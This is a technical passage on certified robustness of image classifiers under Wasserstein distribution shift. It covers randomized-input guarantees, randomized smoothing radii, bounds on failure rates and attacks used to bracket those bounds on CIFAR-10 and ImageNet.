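Suppose two images, x and x′, have the same correct label, and their randomly altered copies follow two different distributions. The base classifier misclassifies a fixed set of images with that label, and the randomized model's chance of failing on x is the probability that an altered copy of x falls in this set. The total variation distance between the two distributions limits how much the probability of any event can differ between them, so it also limits how much the chance of failure can rise from x to x′. This holds for any set of errors, whatever its shape, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network.

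For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, this distance has a simple formula. If x and x′ are s apart, the event that best separates their noisy copies is landing on the x′ side of the plane halfway between them. A noisy copy of x′ lands there with probability Φ(s/(2σ)), and a noisy copy of x with probability Φ(−s/(2σ)). The difference is

ψ(s) = 2Φ(s/(2σ)) − 1 = erf(s/(2√2σ)),

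where erf is the error function, a rescaled version of Φ. The curve ψ starts at zero, rises ever more slowly and levels off at 1, so it is concave.

Now suppose a label-preserving transport plan turns P into Q and moves inputs an average distance of at most ε. Probability that moves a distance s raises the chance of failure by at most ψ(s), so the failure rate rises by at most the average of ψ(s) over the plan. Because ψ is concave, Jensen's inequality puts this average at or below ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε). So

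failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + ψ(ε).

With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, ψ(ε) is erf(0.0707), or 8.0 percentage points, so a randomized model with 80% accuracy before the shift has at least 72% after it. The bound still holds if the adversary concentrates the movement on fewer images. For example, if it moves 10% of the images a distance of 1 and leaves the rest alone, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 × ψ(1), or 6.8 points.

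For small budgets the loss is about 0.4ε/σ. The noise therefore makes the loss grow linearly, with a slope that depends only on σ, whereas an ordinary classifier's loss can grow as the square root of the budget.

### Measuring a shift by its color settings

A change in lighting can alter nearly every pixel of a photograph without changing its content. Kumar and colleagues measure such a change by the size of the color adjustment needed to reproduce it.

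Their color shift has three parameters, one each for red, green and blue. It multiplies each channel by 2 to the power of its parameter, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. The parameters (1, −1, 0) double the red, halve the green and leave the blue unchanged before the rescaling. The distance between two images is the smallest Euclidean length of any parameter vector that turns one into the other, or infinity if no color shift does.

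For an all-white CIFAR-10 image, the shift (1, −1, 0) has a length of 1.41 in the color parameters and a Euclidean length of 28.8 in pixels. At a distance of 28.8, pixel noise with σ = 0.5 gives no guarantee, because ψ is practically 1. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues used color noise with σ = 10. With that noise, the model's accuracy would fall by at most 5.6 points if every image shifted by 1.41 in the color parameters.

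The proof carries over because applying a random color shift δ to an image already shifted by θ is the same as applying a single shift θ + δ to the original. Rescaling doesn't affect this, because the last rescaling cancels any earlier one. Comparing randomly shifted copies of the original and the shifted image therefore reduces to comparing two three-dimensional Gaussian distributions whose centers are separated by the length of θ.

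Brightness and saturation shifts have two parameters, and the distance is the sum of their absolute values. The noise is uniform between 0 and a in each parameter. Two of these distributions whose centers are s apart overlap by at least 1 − s/a, so ψ(ε) is ε/a, up to a maximum of 1. With a = 12, a shift budget of 1.2 lowers the guarantee by 10 percentage points. The proof that these shifts are additive covers only nonnegative parameters.

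For hue, the parameter is an angle of rotation around the color wheel. If the system rotates every image by a random angle from the full circle, an image and its hue-shifted version have the same distribution of altered copies. ψ is then zero, and no hue shift can lower the accuracy. ψ is also zero for color shifts if the system picks one of the three channels at random, rescales it to a maximum of 1 and sets the other two to zero. A color shift only multiplies each channel by a constant, and the rescaling removes that constant.

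### Results on CIFAR-10

Kumar and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 on randomly altered CIFAR-10 images, which took a few hours on one graphics card. To compute the guarantee, they repeatedly drew an image, altered it once at random, and recorded whether the network classified it correctly. From 100,000 draws they calculated a 99.9% lower confidence bound on the accuracy, then subtracted ψ(ε). This took about 25 seconds. The guarantee holds for every Q within the budget, so they never had to measure a distance between two distributions.

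| Shift | Random alteration | Accuracy lost at budget ε | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Gaussian noise in three parameters | erf(ε/(2√2σ)) | Falls as ε grows |
| Color | One channel chosen at random | None | 87.1% at every budget |
| Hue | Rotation by a random angle | None | 87.9% at every budget |
| Brightness and saturation | Uniform noise in two parameters | ε/a | Falls as ε grows |

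The two constant figures are the best Kumar and colleagues found among several levels of training noise. For all three kinds of shift, they also measured the accuracy of two networks that classify images without randomizing them, one trained on ordinary images and one on altered images. The guaranteed accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of the network trained on ordinary images. This comparison is demanding because the guarantee covers the worst shift within the budget, while the measurements used random shifts.

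The guarantee came close to the second network's measured accuracy only when the shifts were small. An engineer who expects ordinary changes in lighting and doesn't need a proof could therefore get much of the benefit just by training on altered images.

The stated confidence is somewhat too high. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so 100,000 draws have to reuse them with new alterations. This measures accuracy very precisely on the test set, but less precisely on new images. At 87% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 0.3 points with 100,000 independent images and could be about 1 point with 10,000.

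A later version of the paper, *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023), repeated the color and brightness experiments with a smaller network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The trends were similar.

### An attacker who picks the easiest images

The theorem also covers deliberate attacks on pixels, using Euclidean distance between images and Gaussian noise on the pixels. An attack that changes images by ε on average stays within an order-1 Wasserstein budget of ε, however unevenly the attacker spreads the changes across images.

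Kumar and colleagues tested what such an attacker could do to an undefended CIFAR-10 network. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, on every test image. They then applied only the changes smaller than a cutoff γ and left the other images alone. This is the nearest-first strategy from the ten-input example, with the distances found by the attack in place of distances to failure. Raising γ uses more of the budget and causes more errors. The undefended network's accuracy under this attack was far below the guaranteed accuracy of the randomized models.

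In the 2023 version, Kumar and colleagues used a 99% upper confidence bound to allow for sampling error in the attacker's average change. They also tried an attacker that doesn't need this estimate. It always makes a change if the length is less than γ, and makes a longer change of length s with probability γ/s, so no image moves more than γ on average. This attacker is weaker because it can't move some images less in order to move others more.

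Attacking the randomized model is harder because no fixed distance guarantees an error, and a change of a given length only raises the chance of one. Kumar and colleagues tried 16 lengths for each image, from 1/8 to 2, and used the longest one that added more than a chosen number of errors per unit of length. This rule tends to move images too far, because the last part of a long move may add very few errors, and the attacker could have used that distance on another image. The accuracies measured under this attack may therefore be higher than in the true worst case.

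The bound also limits how much accuracy can drop from shifted data to clean data. Some people alter images before publishing them, for example to protect their privacy, so that a network trained on the altered images will do badly on clean ones. If the alterations have an average length of at most ε, a randomized model's accuracy on clean images is at least its accuracy on altered ones minus ψ(ε). When Kumar and colleagues tested this with a noise level of 0.4, the two accuracies were similar, but both were substantially lower than without the noise.

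### What the guarantee costs

More noise makes ψ smaller but also makes images harder to classify. Suppose a randomized model is 80% accurate with σ = 0.5 and 70% accurate with σ = 1. At a budget of 0.1, the guarantees are 72% and 66%. At a budget of 0.5, they are 42% and 50%. The noisier model has the better guarantee once the budget exceeds about 0.26, but it is 10 points less accurate when there is no shift.

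The guarantee also covers only the randomized model. If an engineer removes the noise to improve accuracy, the theorem does not limit the base classifier's failure rate. With the noise, the system can give different answers to the same photograph. The noise also has to be fresh each time, because an attacker who knows it in advance faces an ordinary classifier with a known offset.

The color guarantee covers only color shifts. If evening light changes the colors of a photograph and also lengthens the shadows, no setting of the three parameters reproduces the change. The distance between the original and the changed photograph is then infinite, and a shift that includes such photographs is outside the ball at every budget. The figure of 87.1% at every budget therefore does not apply to such shifts. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their distances are fixed in advance and may not suit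 more complicated changes in appearance.

The remaining looseness in the guarantee comes from ignoring how far images are from failure. Suppose two randomized models are both 90% accurate with σ = 0.5. In the first, every image is 0.64 from a flat error boundary and fails 10% of the time. In the second, 90% of the images are 5 from a flat boundary and almost never fail, while the other 10% are so far on the wrong side that they always fail. With an order-1 budget of 0.1, the adversary can lower the first model's accuracy by at most 6.7 points and the second's by at most 1.6. The theorem's bound is 8.0 points for both because it depends only on the budget and the noise level.

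An analyst would need to know each image's chance of failing, and how fast that chance could rise, to get the smaller figures. Estimating both takes many noisy copies of every image, while the theorem requires only one per image.

### Later improvements

Chu's concave curve is one way to use this extra information. The proof also applies Jensen's inequality to a concave bound, but that bound reflects how fast the loss can grow around the test inputs. For the randomized model's chance of failure, the curve gives exactly 6.7 and 1.6 points in the two examples. The curve also accounts for the order, so with the same budget at order 2, the first model can lose at most 4.0 points, while ψ still allows 8.0.

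Another improvement uses the model's accuracy before the shift. The total variation bound is tight only for an image that goes from just under a 50% chance of failing to just over it. An image that the randomized model classifies correctly 90% of the time has further to fall. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, use a sharper bound for this case. If the model is right with probability β on an image, then after a change of length at most r it is still right with probability at least

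Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).

They prove that this expression is convex in β, so its average over all images is at least its value at the average β. For 90% accuracy, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the guarantee is 86.0%, compared with 82.0% from the total variation bound.

Their own application is conformal prediction, in which a system returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Here β is the chance that the set contains the correct label. On 5,000 ImageNet images, their method took under 3 minutes with one noisy copy per image, while an earlier method that gave comparable sets needed 128 copies per image and almost 6 hours. However, their method's set for a given image varies more from run to run.

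The sharper bound applies to an adversary with a separate limit on each image, which corresponds to a Wasserstein distance of infinite order. It fails when only the average distance is limited. In the first example above, moving every image by 0.1 lowers the accuracy to 86.0%, but moving about 11% of the images by 0.94, which is the same distance on average, lowers it to 83.3%.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, November 2026) uses one noisy copy of each image to decide whether to trust the answer. The decision rule is first tuned on a sample of unlabeled images so that, on average, the system approves an answer that an attack has changed for at most a chosen share of future images, such as 5%. On ImageNet, with attacks of length up to 0.14, the rule approved 56% of images using 51 runs of the network per image, 50 of them to choose the label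 by majority vote. The usual method, which certifies each image separately, approved 70% but needed 2,000 runs. A combined version approved 72% with an average of 829 runs by using the slower check only when the faster one rejected an image.

This guarantee also assumes a fixed limit on the change to each image. It counts an answer as a failure only if the attack changed it, so an answer that was already wrong can still be approved.

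## A smoothed image classifier: turning certified radii into a guarantee under shift

Kumar and colleagues' guarantee, which comes from randomizing the input, does not account for how far each image is from failure. Certified radii provide some of that information. Researchers usually report them as a curve of certified accuracy at several radii. The curve is intended for attacks with a separate limit on the change to each image, but it also bounds the failure rate of a population whose images shift by a limited average amount.

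### A bound from one point on the curve

Suppose a classifier's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 60%. This means that for 60% of images, the classifier is right and no change smaller than 0.5 can make it fail. Under any transport plan from the original distribution to a distribution Q in the Wasserstein ball, probability mass that ends in the failure region either started on one of the other 40% of images or moved at least 0.5.

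Markov's inequality limits the second group. If the average p-th power of the distance moved is at most ε^p, the share of probability that moves at least r is at most ε^p/r^p. So for any radius r,

worst-case failure rate ≤ (1 − certified accuracy at r) + (ε/r)^p.

With a budget of 0.05, the second term is 10% at order 1 and 1% at order 2, so the bounds are 50% and 41%. The order-1 bound is the same as that of Campi and colleagues, who also prove it with Markov's inequality, except that certified accuracy replaces the exact pointwise robust failure rate. That rate is hard to compute for a neural network, but any method that proves radii gives a lower bound on certified accuracy.

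### Using every radius

The bound improves if the analyst knows every image's radius and uses these radii in place of the distances in the duality formula, as with the radii from score margins. A misclassified image has a radius of zero here, even if the classifier would give the same wrong answer to every image nearby.

At order 1, we can read this sharper bound off the certified accuracy curve. Write r for 1/λ. An image with certified radius R contributes max(0, 1 − R/r) to the formula, which is the fraction of the radii between 0 and r at which the image is not certified. Averaging over the images gives

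worst-case failure rate ≤ 1 − (average certified accuracy over radii from 0 to r) + ε/r.

Certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows, so its average from 0 to r is at least its value at r. The sharper bound is therefore never worse than the Markov bound with the same r. If certified accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% at radius zero to 60% at 0.5, its average is 70%, and the bound at order 1 drops from 50% to 40%. At order p, the average is taken over radii whose p-th powers are evenly spread between 0 and r^p, which gives more weight to the larger radii.

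### How smoothing certifies one image

Certified radii for large networks often come from randomized smoothing, though deterministic verifiers can also supply them. A *smoothed classifier* adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs a base classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. The ideal smoothed classifier returns the label that is most probable under the noise, so it always gives the same answer for a given image, unlike the randomized model of Kumar and colleagues.

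Suppose the base classifier gives the correct label to a share p of the noisy copies. By the same bound that Zargarbashi and colleagues use for a single noisy copy, a change of length s to the image leaves this share at or above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The worst case is a base classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. The correct label keeps its majority as long as this expression is above one half, which gives a certified radius of

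σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and a share of 99% gives 0.58.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves this, along with a version that also uses the runner-up's share. Earlier proofs by Lecuyer et al. and Li et al. gave smaller radii for the same shares. Cohen et al. showed that their radii cannot be made larger without knowing more about the base classifier. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the method worked on ImageNet at a time when other certified defenses did not. One of the paper's classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5.

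Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a 99.9% lower confidence bound on that label's share of the votes. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, and trains a second network to predict the vote shares instead.

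### Two published curves

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) certified one ResNet-110 network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. The smoothed classifier labelled 78.7% of the images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 55.25% at radius 0.3, 39.17% at 0.5 and 24.03% at 0.7.

With a budget of 0.05 at order 1, the Markov bound is lowest at r = 0.3, where it is 44.75% + 0.05/0.3, or 61.4%. For the sharper bound, we round each radius down to the nearest published value, which can only make the bound higher. This puts 44.75% of images at distance zero, 16.08% at 0.3, 15.14% at 0.5 and 24.03% at 0.7. Moving all the images at 0.3 to failure uses 0.0482 of the budget, and the rest can move another 0.35% of images from distance 0.5, so the bound is 61.2%.

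The improvement is tiny because the rounding treats every image with a radius below 0.3 as a failure. If certified accuracy falls in a straight line between the published values, the bound is between 49% and 53%, depending on how many correct answers have a very small radius. This range is an estimate, not a guarantee, but anyone with the 10,000 individual radii can compute the exact bound by sorting them.

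A better-trained classifier lowers the bounds on worst-case failure probability. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. The diffusion model estimates some of the noise incorrectly, so the cleaned images differ from those the base classifier was trained on. They therefore search for noise that leads to errors after cleaning and train the base classifier on the resulting cleaned images. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy was 69.6%, 62.8%, 54.6% and 46.6% at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

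| Budget and order | Khilji and colleagues, best single radius | Khilji and colleagues, all published radii | Hedayatnia and colleagues, best single radius | Hedayatnia and colleagues, all published radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, order 1 | 48.1% | 48.1% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| 0.05, order 1 | 61.4% | 61.2% | 47.2% | 43.8% |
| 0.1, order 1 | 78.1% | 71.2% | 57.2% | 51.0% |
| 0.05, order 2 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
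| 0.1, order 2 | 55.9% | 55.9% | 41.2% | 39.5% |

The two bounds agree when the budget runs out before the adversary has moved all the images at the smallest published radius.

The sharper bound is valid only if all the points on the curve come from one classifier. The four figures from Hedayatnia and colleagues share a clean accuracy of 75.2%, which suggests they come from one classifier. Many tables list the best result at each radius. The ImageNet figures that Cohen and colleagues present first come from three noise levels, with 49% at radius 0.5 from σ = 0.25 and 12% at radius 3 from σ = 1. No single classifier has that curve, so a bound computed from it could be too low.

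These guarantees are weak. At order 1, even the method of Kumar and colleagues would probably give a better one for the network that Khilji and colleagues tested. With σ = 0.25 and a budget of 0.05, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues limits the loss of accuracy to 8.0 percentage points. Their randomized model's bound would be lower than majority voting's, even on the reading of the curve most favorable to voting, if the network classified more than about 59% of single noisy copies correctly. Majority voting is more useful at higher orders, where its bound falls while the theorem still allows a loss of 8.0 points.

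### How large is a budget of 0.05?

Khilji and colleagues also ran the classifier on 2,021 images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. The failure rate rose from 21% to 35%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.3 fell from 55% to 39%.

The two curves give a rough lower limit on the size of this shift. Moving an image by a distance s changes its exact certified radius by at most s, where a wrong answer has a radius of zero. So if a label-preserving plan moves the images by ε on average, the average radius changes by at most ε. This average is the area under the certified accuracy curve. Interpolation between the published values gives a difference of about 0.1 between the two areas, so a budget of 0.05 at order 1 is too small to cover the change from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1.

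At a budget of 0.1, the bound is 71%, twice the failure rate on CIFAR-10.1. The true distance between the two sets could be much larger than 0.1, because they contain different photographs and most differences between photographs don't affect the radius. Euclidean budgets of this size are better suited to small disturbances to existing images than to a new collection of images.

### Abstentions

Khilji and colleagues obtained no positive radius for 8.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. The bound counts these images as failures, although the smoothed classifier may classify some of them correctly. This usually loosens the bound only slightly, because an image that is barely certifiable is likely to be close to failure, and the adversary would move it early anyway.

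Other images have a positive radius but still count as failures because the classifier labels them incorrectly. The classifier chose the right label for 78.7% of images and had a positive radius for 91.2%, so at least 12.5% of images are in this group. Using the share of images with a positive radius as the certified accuracy would give a bound that is much too low.

Abstentions in actual use are a separate problem, because the theorem is about the ideal smoothed classifier, while a real system has to estimate the leading label from a limited number of noisy copies. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains if that label is not far enough ahead. The probability that it returns a label other than the ideal classifier's is at most 0.1%. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000.

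If abstaining is safe, for example because a person then looks at the image, the rate of wrong answers after the shift is guaranteed to be at most the bound plus 0.1 percentage points. If abstaining counts as a failure, the certified radii overstate the distance to failure. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the system abstain with a change slightly shorter than the certified radius, because this makes the two leading labels almost equally likely.

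The remedy is to certify that the correct label keeps a clear majority. If the system reliably answers whenever the correct label has a share of at least q, the same argument gives a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). For p = 90%, q = 60% and σ = 0.25, the radius falls from 0.32 to 0.26.

### The cap on the radius

Even if all n noisy copies of an image get the same label, the lower confidence bound on that label's share is α^(1/n), where α is the allowed error probability, so no image can have a certified radius above σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For σ = 0.25 and α = 0.1%, this cap is 0.62 with 1,000 copies, 0.80 with 10,000 and 0.95 with 100,000.

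The cap does not change the 61.2% bound above, because it shortens only radii beyond the threshold distance. For the network that Khilji and colleagues tested, the cap starts to matter at order-1 budgets above roughly 0.12, when the adversary can move all the images with smaller radii.

The maximum radius matters sooner for a very accurate classifier. If a classifier never failed and every image had the maximum radius of 0.80, the bound at a budget of 0.05 would still be 0.05/0.80, or 6.3%, at order 1 and 0.4% at order 2. Halving the order-1 bound by drawing more copies would take about 90 billion copies per image. Doubling σ would also halve it, with some loss of accuracy.

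### From the test set to the population

All these percentages apply to a ball around the test images, but the engineer wants a guarantee for a ball around the population those images came from.

For a fixed λ, the only unknown in the formula is the population average of max(0, 1 − λR^p), where R is the certified radius. Every image contributes a number between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With confidence 1 − δ, the population average exceeds the average over N independent test images by at most

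√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

For 10,000 images and 99.9% confidence, this margin is 1.9 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of pixels, because it uses only one number from each image.

The analyst would normally choose λ after seeing the radii, but Hoeffding's inequality requires λ to be fixed beforehand. Campi and colleagues handle the corresponding problem by trying 30 values of their radius and giving each a thirtieth of the error probability. Doing the same here would raise the margin above from 1.9 points to 2.3. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality avoids this increase because it gives the same 1.9-point margin for the whole certified accuracy curve at once. The bound depends only on an average of the curve, so it then holds for every λ and every budget.

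The radii are estimates, and each one can be too long with a probability of up to 0.1%. A wrong radius can lower an image's contribution by at most 1, so adding another 0.1 points covers this. For the classifier of Khilji and colleagues, the order-1 bound at a budget of 0.05 rises from 61.2% to 63.2%. For the classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues, the margin with 500 images is 8.3 points, so the bound rises from 43.8% to 52.2%. Most of the gap between the two classifiers remains, but the second classifier's margin from certifying only 500 images is larger than the improvement from using all its published radii.

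### Why not enlarge the ball?

The alternative is to use a ball around the test set that is large enough to contain the population, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do. This fails for images because the necessary radius shrinks only as N^(−1/m), where N is the number of test images and m is the dimension of each image. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so going from one image to 10,000 reduces the radius by only 0.3%.

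In the two-spheres problem, the extra budget would have to be large. The closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart, so the ball would need a radius of about 1.25 to cover sampling error alone. That is seven times the average distance to the errors that the search found.

The radius also depends on facts that the analyst may not know. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) gives a formula for it whose constants depend on the dimension and on how quickly the population's tails decay. Gokavarapu and colleagues include sampling error in the budget and leave the choice of formula open for the same reason. Chu accepts a rate of N^(−1/m) instead of the usual 1/√N to get a worst-case bound that can still be useful for some networks with very many parameters.

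The advantage of an enlarged ball is that, if it contains the population, the guarantee holds for every design, including one the engineer chose using the same data. The 1.9-point margin assumes that the classifier was fixed before anyone looked at the test images. Choosing the best of 100 classifiers on those images raises the margin to 2.4 points, which is still small. Training on them would require a much larger margin, because training chooses among a vast number of possible networks. For smooth losses, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) accounts for this with a sampling term that grows with the number of model parameters, again without enlarging the ball.

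### What has to match

The radii and the budget must use the same norm and units. Gaussian smoothing gives Euclidean radii, so the budget has to limit Euclidean distance. In the maximum norm, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 guarantees only a radius of 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255 for each of the image's 3072 values. Khilji and colleagues add noise to pixel values between 0 and 1, before the network rescales them. If the rescaling divides by 0.25, an engineer who measures the shift afterwards will get distances four times as long as those between the original pixel values.

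The bound also needs the label-preserving cost, because each radius is a proof about one image and its original correct label.

Finally, the engineer must deploy the same system that the proof describes. Khilji and colleagues found that, in one case, a small change to the voting rule made the radii invalid. They tested a network from AuditVotes, a defense by Lai and colleagues that discards a noisy copy unless the network gives some label a probability above 90%. The released code puts the winning label's share of the remaining votes into the smoothing formula.

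This share can be misleading. If nine out of ten copies are discarded and the correct label gets 90% of the remaining votes, only 9% of all copies were both kept and given that label. The smoothing proof applies to the 9%. The share of kept votes can change much faster than this fraction as the image is perturbed, because the number of kept copies changes too.

Khilji and colleagues give an example on the real line with σ = 1. The system labels readings below −1 as 0 and readings above 1 as 1, and discards those in between. At −0.1, 57.6% of the kept readings have label 0, which would give a radius of 0.19. By symmetry, however, the answer changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

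Attacks on 128 CIFAR-10.1 images also changed the real network's answer inside the claimed radius for 12 of them, as tests with fresh noise confirmed. Counting discarded copies in the total makes the radii valid, but it lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from the claimed 60.1% to 32.0%. With a budget of 0.05 at order 1, the claimed radii would bound the worst-case failure rate at 45.0%. The valid radii bound it at 65.1%, which is worse than the 61.2% for the same network without the filter.

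The proof still holds for some kinds of filtering. If the set of noisy copies that the system keeps is convex, the ordinary formula is valid for the share of kept votes. The proof also holds when a step changes every noisy copy by the same rule and discards none, because that step becomes part of the base classifier. The diffusion model of Hedayatnia and colleagues is such a step.

### Robust trajectories give a Wasserstein guarantee

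The same conversion works for systems other than classifiers. Pantazis and Chong choose their regions for the state of a moving system by minimizing the regions' total size plus a penalty for recorded trajectories that fall outside them. To make the regions robust, they also include copies of each trajectory altered by up to a radius R.

After the calculation, they count the recorded trajectories that some allowed change takes onto or past the edge of a region. They call this count the *adversarial complexity*, s. A formula from Campi and colleagues converts s, the number of trajectories and a chosen confidence level into an upper bound, written ε̄(s), on the pointwise robust failure rate. Their theorem states that, with the chosen confidence,

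worst-case failure rate ≤ ε̄(s) + μ/R,

where μ is the order-1 transport budget. This is the Markov bound again, with ε̄(s) in place of the uncertified share. It needs no separate test set, because the formula for ε̄ already allows for the fact that the same trajectories determined the regions.

Robust design lowers the first term. In the aircraft example of Campi and colleagues, 108 of the 1,350 training points counted toward the complexity of an ordinary predictor, which gave an upper bound of 12.0% on its pointwise robust failure rate. For a predictor built to withstand the changes, only 14 points counted and the upper bound was 2.9%, but the band was 18% wider.

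Pantazis and Chong tested their theorem with five sets of 1,000 simulated trajectories. They then drew 3,000 trajectories from the shifted system, whose distance from the original was at most 0.0243. The measured failure rate was below the bound for all three shapes of region they tried: balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes (a kind of symmetric polytope).

How informative the bound is depends on R, which they do not state for this experiment. With R = 0.03, the size of the changes in one of their earlier experiments, the second term alone would be 0.0243/0.03, or 81%. Lowering it to 10% would require R = 0.243. The starting positions in that experiment varied only from −0.6 to 0.6 in one direction and from −0.45 to 0.45 in the other, so regions with a clearance of 0.243 around most trajectories would have to be large.

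Campi and colleagues show how close this kind of bound can come to the failure rate under shift when the budget is small. For their 500 points in a disk, the best of 30 radii, 0.023, gave a bound of 20.9%, while the more damaging of their two shifts produced a failure rate of 11.8%. With 2,000 points and a budget of 0.0001, the bound was 6.6% and the failure rate was 3.7%. Part of the gap comes from using a single radius. As with certified accuracy, an analyst with valid bounds at many radii can replace the first term with its average over radii from 0 to R.

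## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers: bracketing the distance between attacks and verifiers

Certified radii alone don't tell us how far the bound computed from them is above the true worst-case failure rate. Campi and colleagues could check this for their points in a disk because the failure region was simple enough to construct a damaging shift by hand. For a neural network, an attack can find such a shift by searching for an error near each input. The length of the change it finds is the input's attack distance. The nearest error may be closer, so an attack distance is an upper bound on the distance to failure, while a certified radius is a lower bound. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same distinction between attacks and verifiers, and adds that an attack can't prove its bound is tight.

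In the duality formula, attack distances therefore give a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate, and certified radii give an upper bound.

### Why exact distances are rare

A network of ReLU units divides the input space into pieces, and its scores are linear within each piece. Finding the nearest error within one piece is easy, but the number of pieces can double with every unit added. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that verification is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the network's size.

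The first exact methods worked only on tiny networks. That paper used a solver called Reluplex, starting from the output of the Carlini–Wagner attack, to find the provably nearest misclassified inputs for a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. Reluplex could take a few hours to check one input to a network with 300 hidden units, according to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018).

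Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, were two to three orders of magnitude faster at finding these distances. Mixed-integer programs, like those for planning with a chance constraint, contain yes-or-no variables. Here each variable records whether a ReLU unit is on. If the unit's input z is between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output y satisfies

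y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − l(1 − b), where b is 0 or 1.

Setting b = 1 forces y = z, and setting b = 0 forces y = 0. The solver finds the smallest change to the image that satisfies these constraints at every unit and gives some wrong label at least as high a score as the correct one. The length of that change is the exact distance to failure. A unit whose input z can't change sign needs no yes-or-no variable, so narrow ranges for z make the problem much easier.

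For one classifier of MNIST digits, Tjeng and colleagues found errors within a maximum-norm distance of 0.1 for some of the images and proved that the rest had none, so the pointwise robust failure rate at that radius was exactly 4.38%. For the much larger networks that classify photographs, an analyst can usually only bracket this rate between a lower and an upper bound.

### Searching for nearby errors

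A minimum-distance attack searches for the closest error it can find, whereas many other attacks search for any error within a fixed radius. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the length of the change to the image plus a penalty that disappears once the network makes an error. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest point where the linear version would make an error, and repeats. If the correct label's score leads by 3 and the gradient of that lead has Euclidean length 10, the first step has length 3/10.

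Le and colleagues use a simpler search. For each correctly classified CIFAR-10 image, they take the three wrong labels with the highest scores. For each wrong label, they change the image in small steps that raise the wrong label's score relative to the correct label's. They measure changes in the maximum norm, so every step changes each pixel value by up to 2/255. They take at most 16 steps per label.

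When a step first causes an error, the boundary of the failure region lies between the last two images. The search tests their midpoint and keeps the half that still contains the boundary. It does this eight times, which shrinks the interval to 1/256 of the step's length. Of the misclassified images found for the three labels, the search keeps the one closest to the original image.

Le and colleagues also refine the output of other attacks this way, with 12 bisection steps along the straight line from the original image to the error. This lowered the average accuracy under attack by 3 to 20 percentage points at orders 1 and 2, depending on the attack and the dataset.

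### Choosing which images to move

The second stage decides how much probability to move from each image to each nearby candidate. If w is the probability moved from an image to a candidate at distance d, a linear program maximizes the total probability on errors, subject to

(sum of w × d^p over all moves) ≤ ε^p,

and to the condition that no image sends out more probability than it has. At infinite order, the program instead forbids every move longer than ε.

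The solution describes a distribution within the transport budget, so its failure rate can't exceed the worst-case rate. This holds even if the first search was poor. If the search finds no error for an image, the program leaves that image unchanged.

For the failure indicator, only the closest error found for each image matters, so the linear program reduces to moving the images closest to their errors first. Le and colleagues need the more general linear program for losses such as cross-entropy, where a farther candidate may have a higher loss.

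Bai, Jiang and colleagues used a one-stage attack that moves each image, with all its probability, to a single destination. For three ResNet-18 networks at order 2, refining that attack's errors and reallocating the probability lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 15 points. Almost all of this drop must come from finding closer errors and choosing better which images to move, because splitting an image's probability adds less than 0.02 points to the failure rate with 5,000 or more images.

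### Results for 18 networks

The first of these networks classifies 84.59% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The table gives its accuracy after the worst shift found with a budget of 8/255, using four different first-stage searches.

| Search for errors | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues' search | 12.89% | 25.19% | 58.54% |
| Wasserstein gradient attack of Bai, Jiang and colleagues | 18.39% | 31.42% | 62.28% |
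| Minimum-margin attack | 17.31% | 32.74% | 56.01% |
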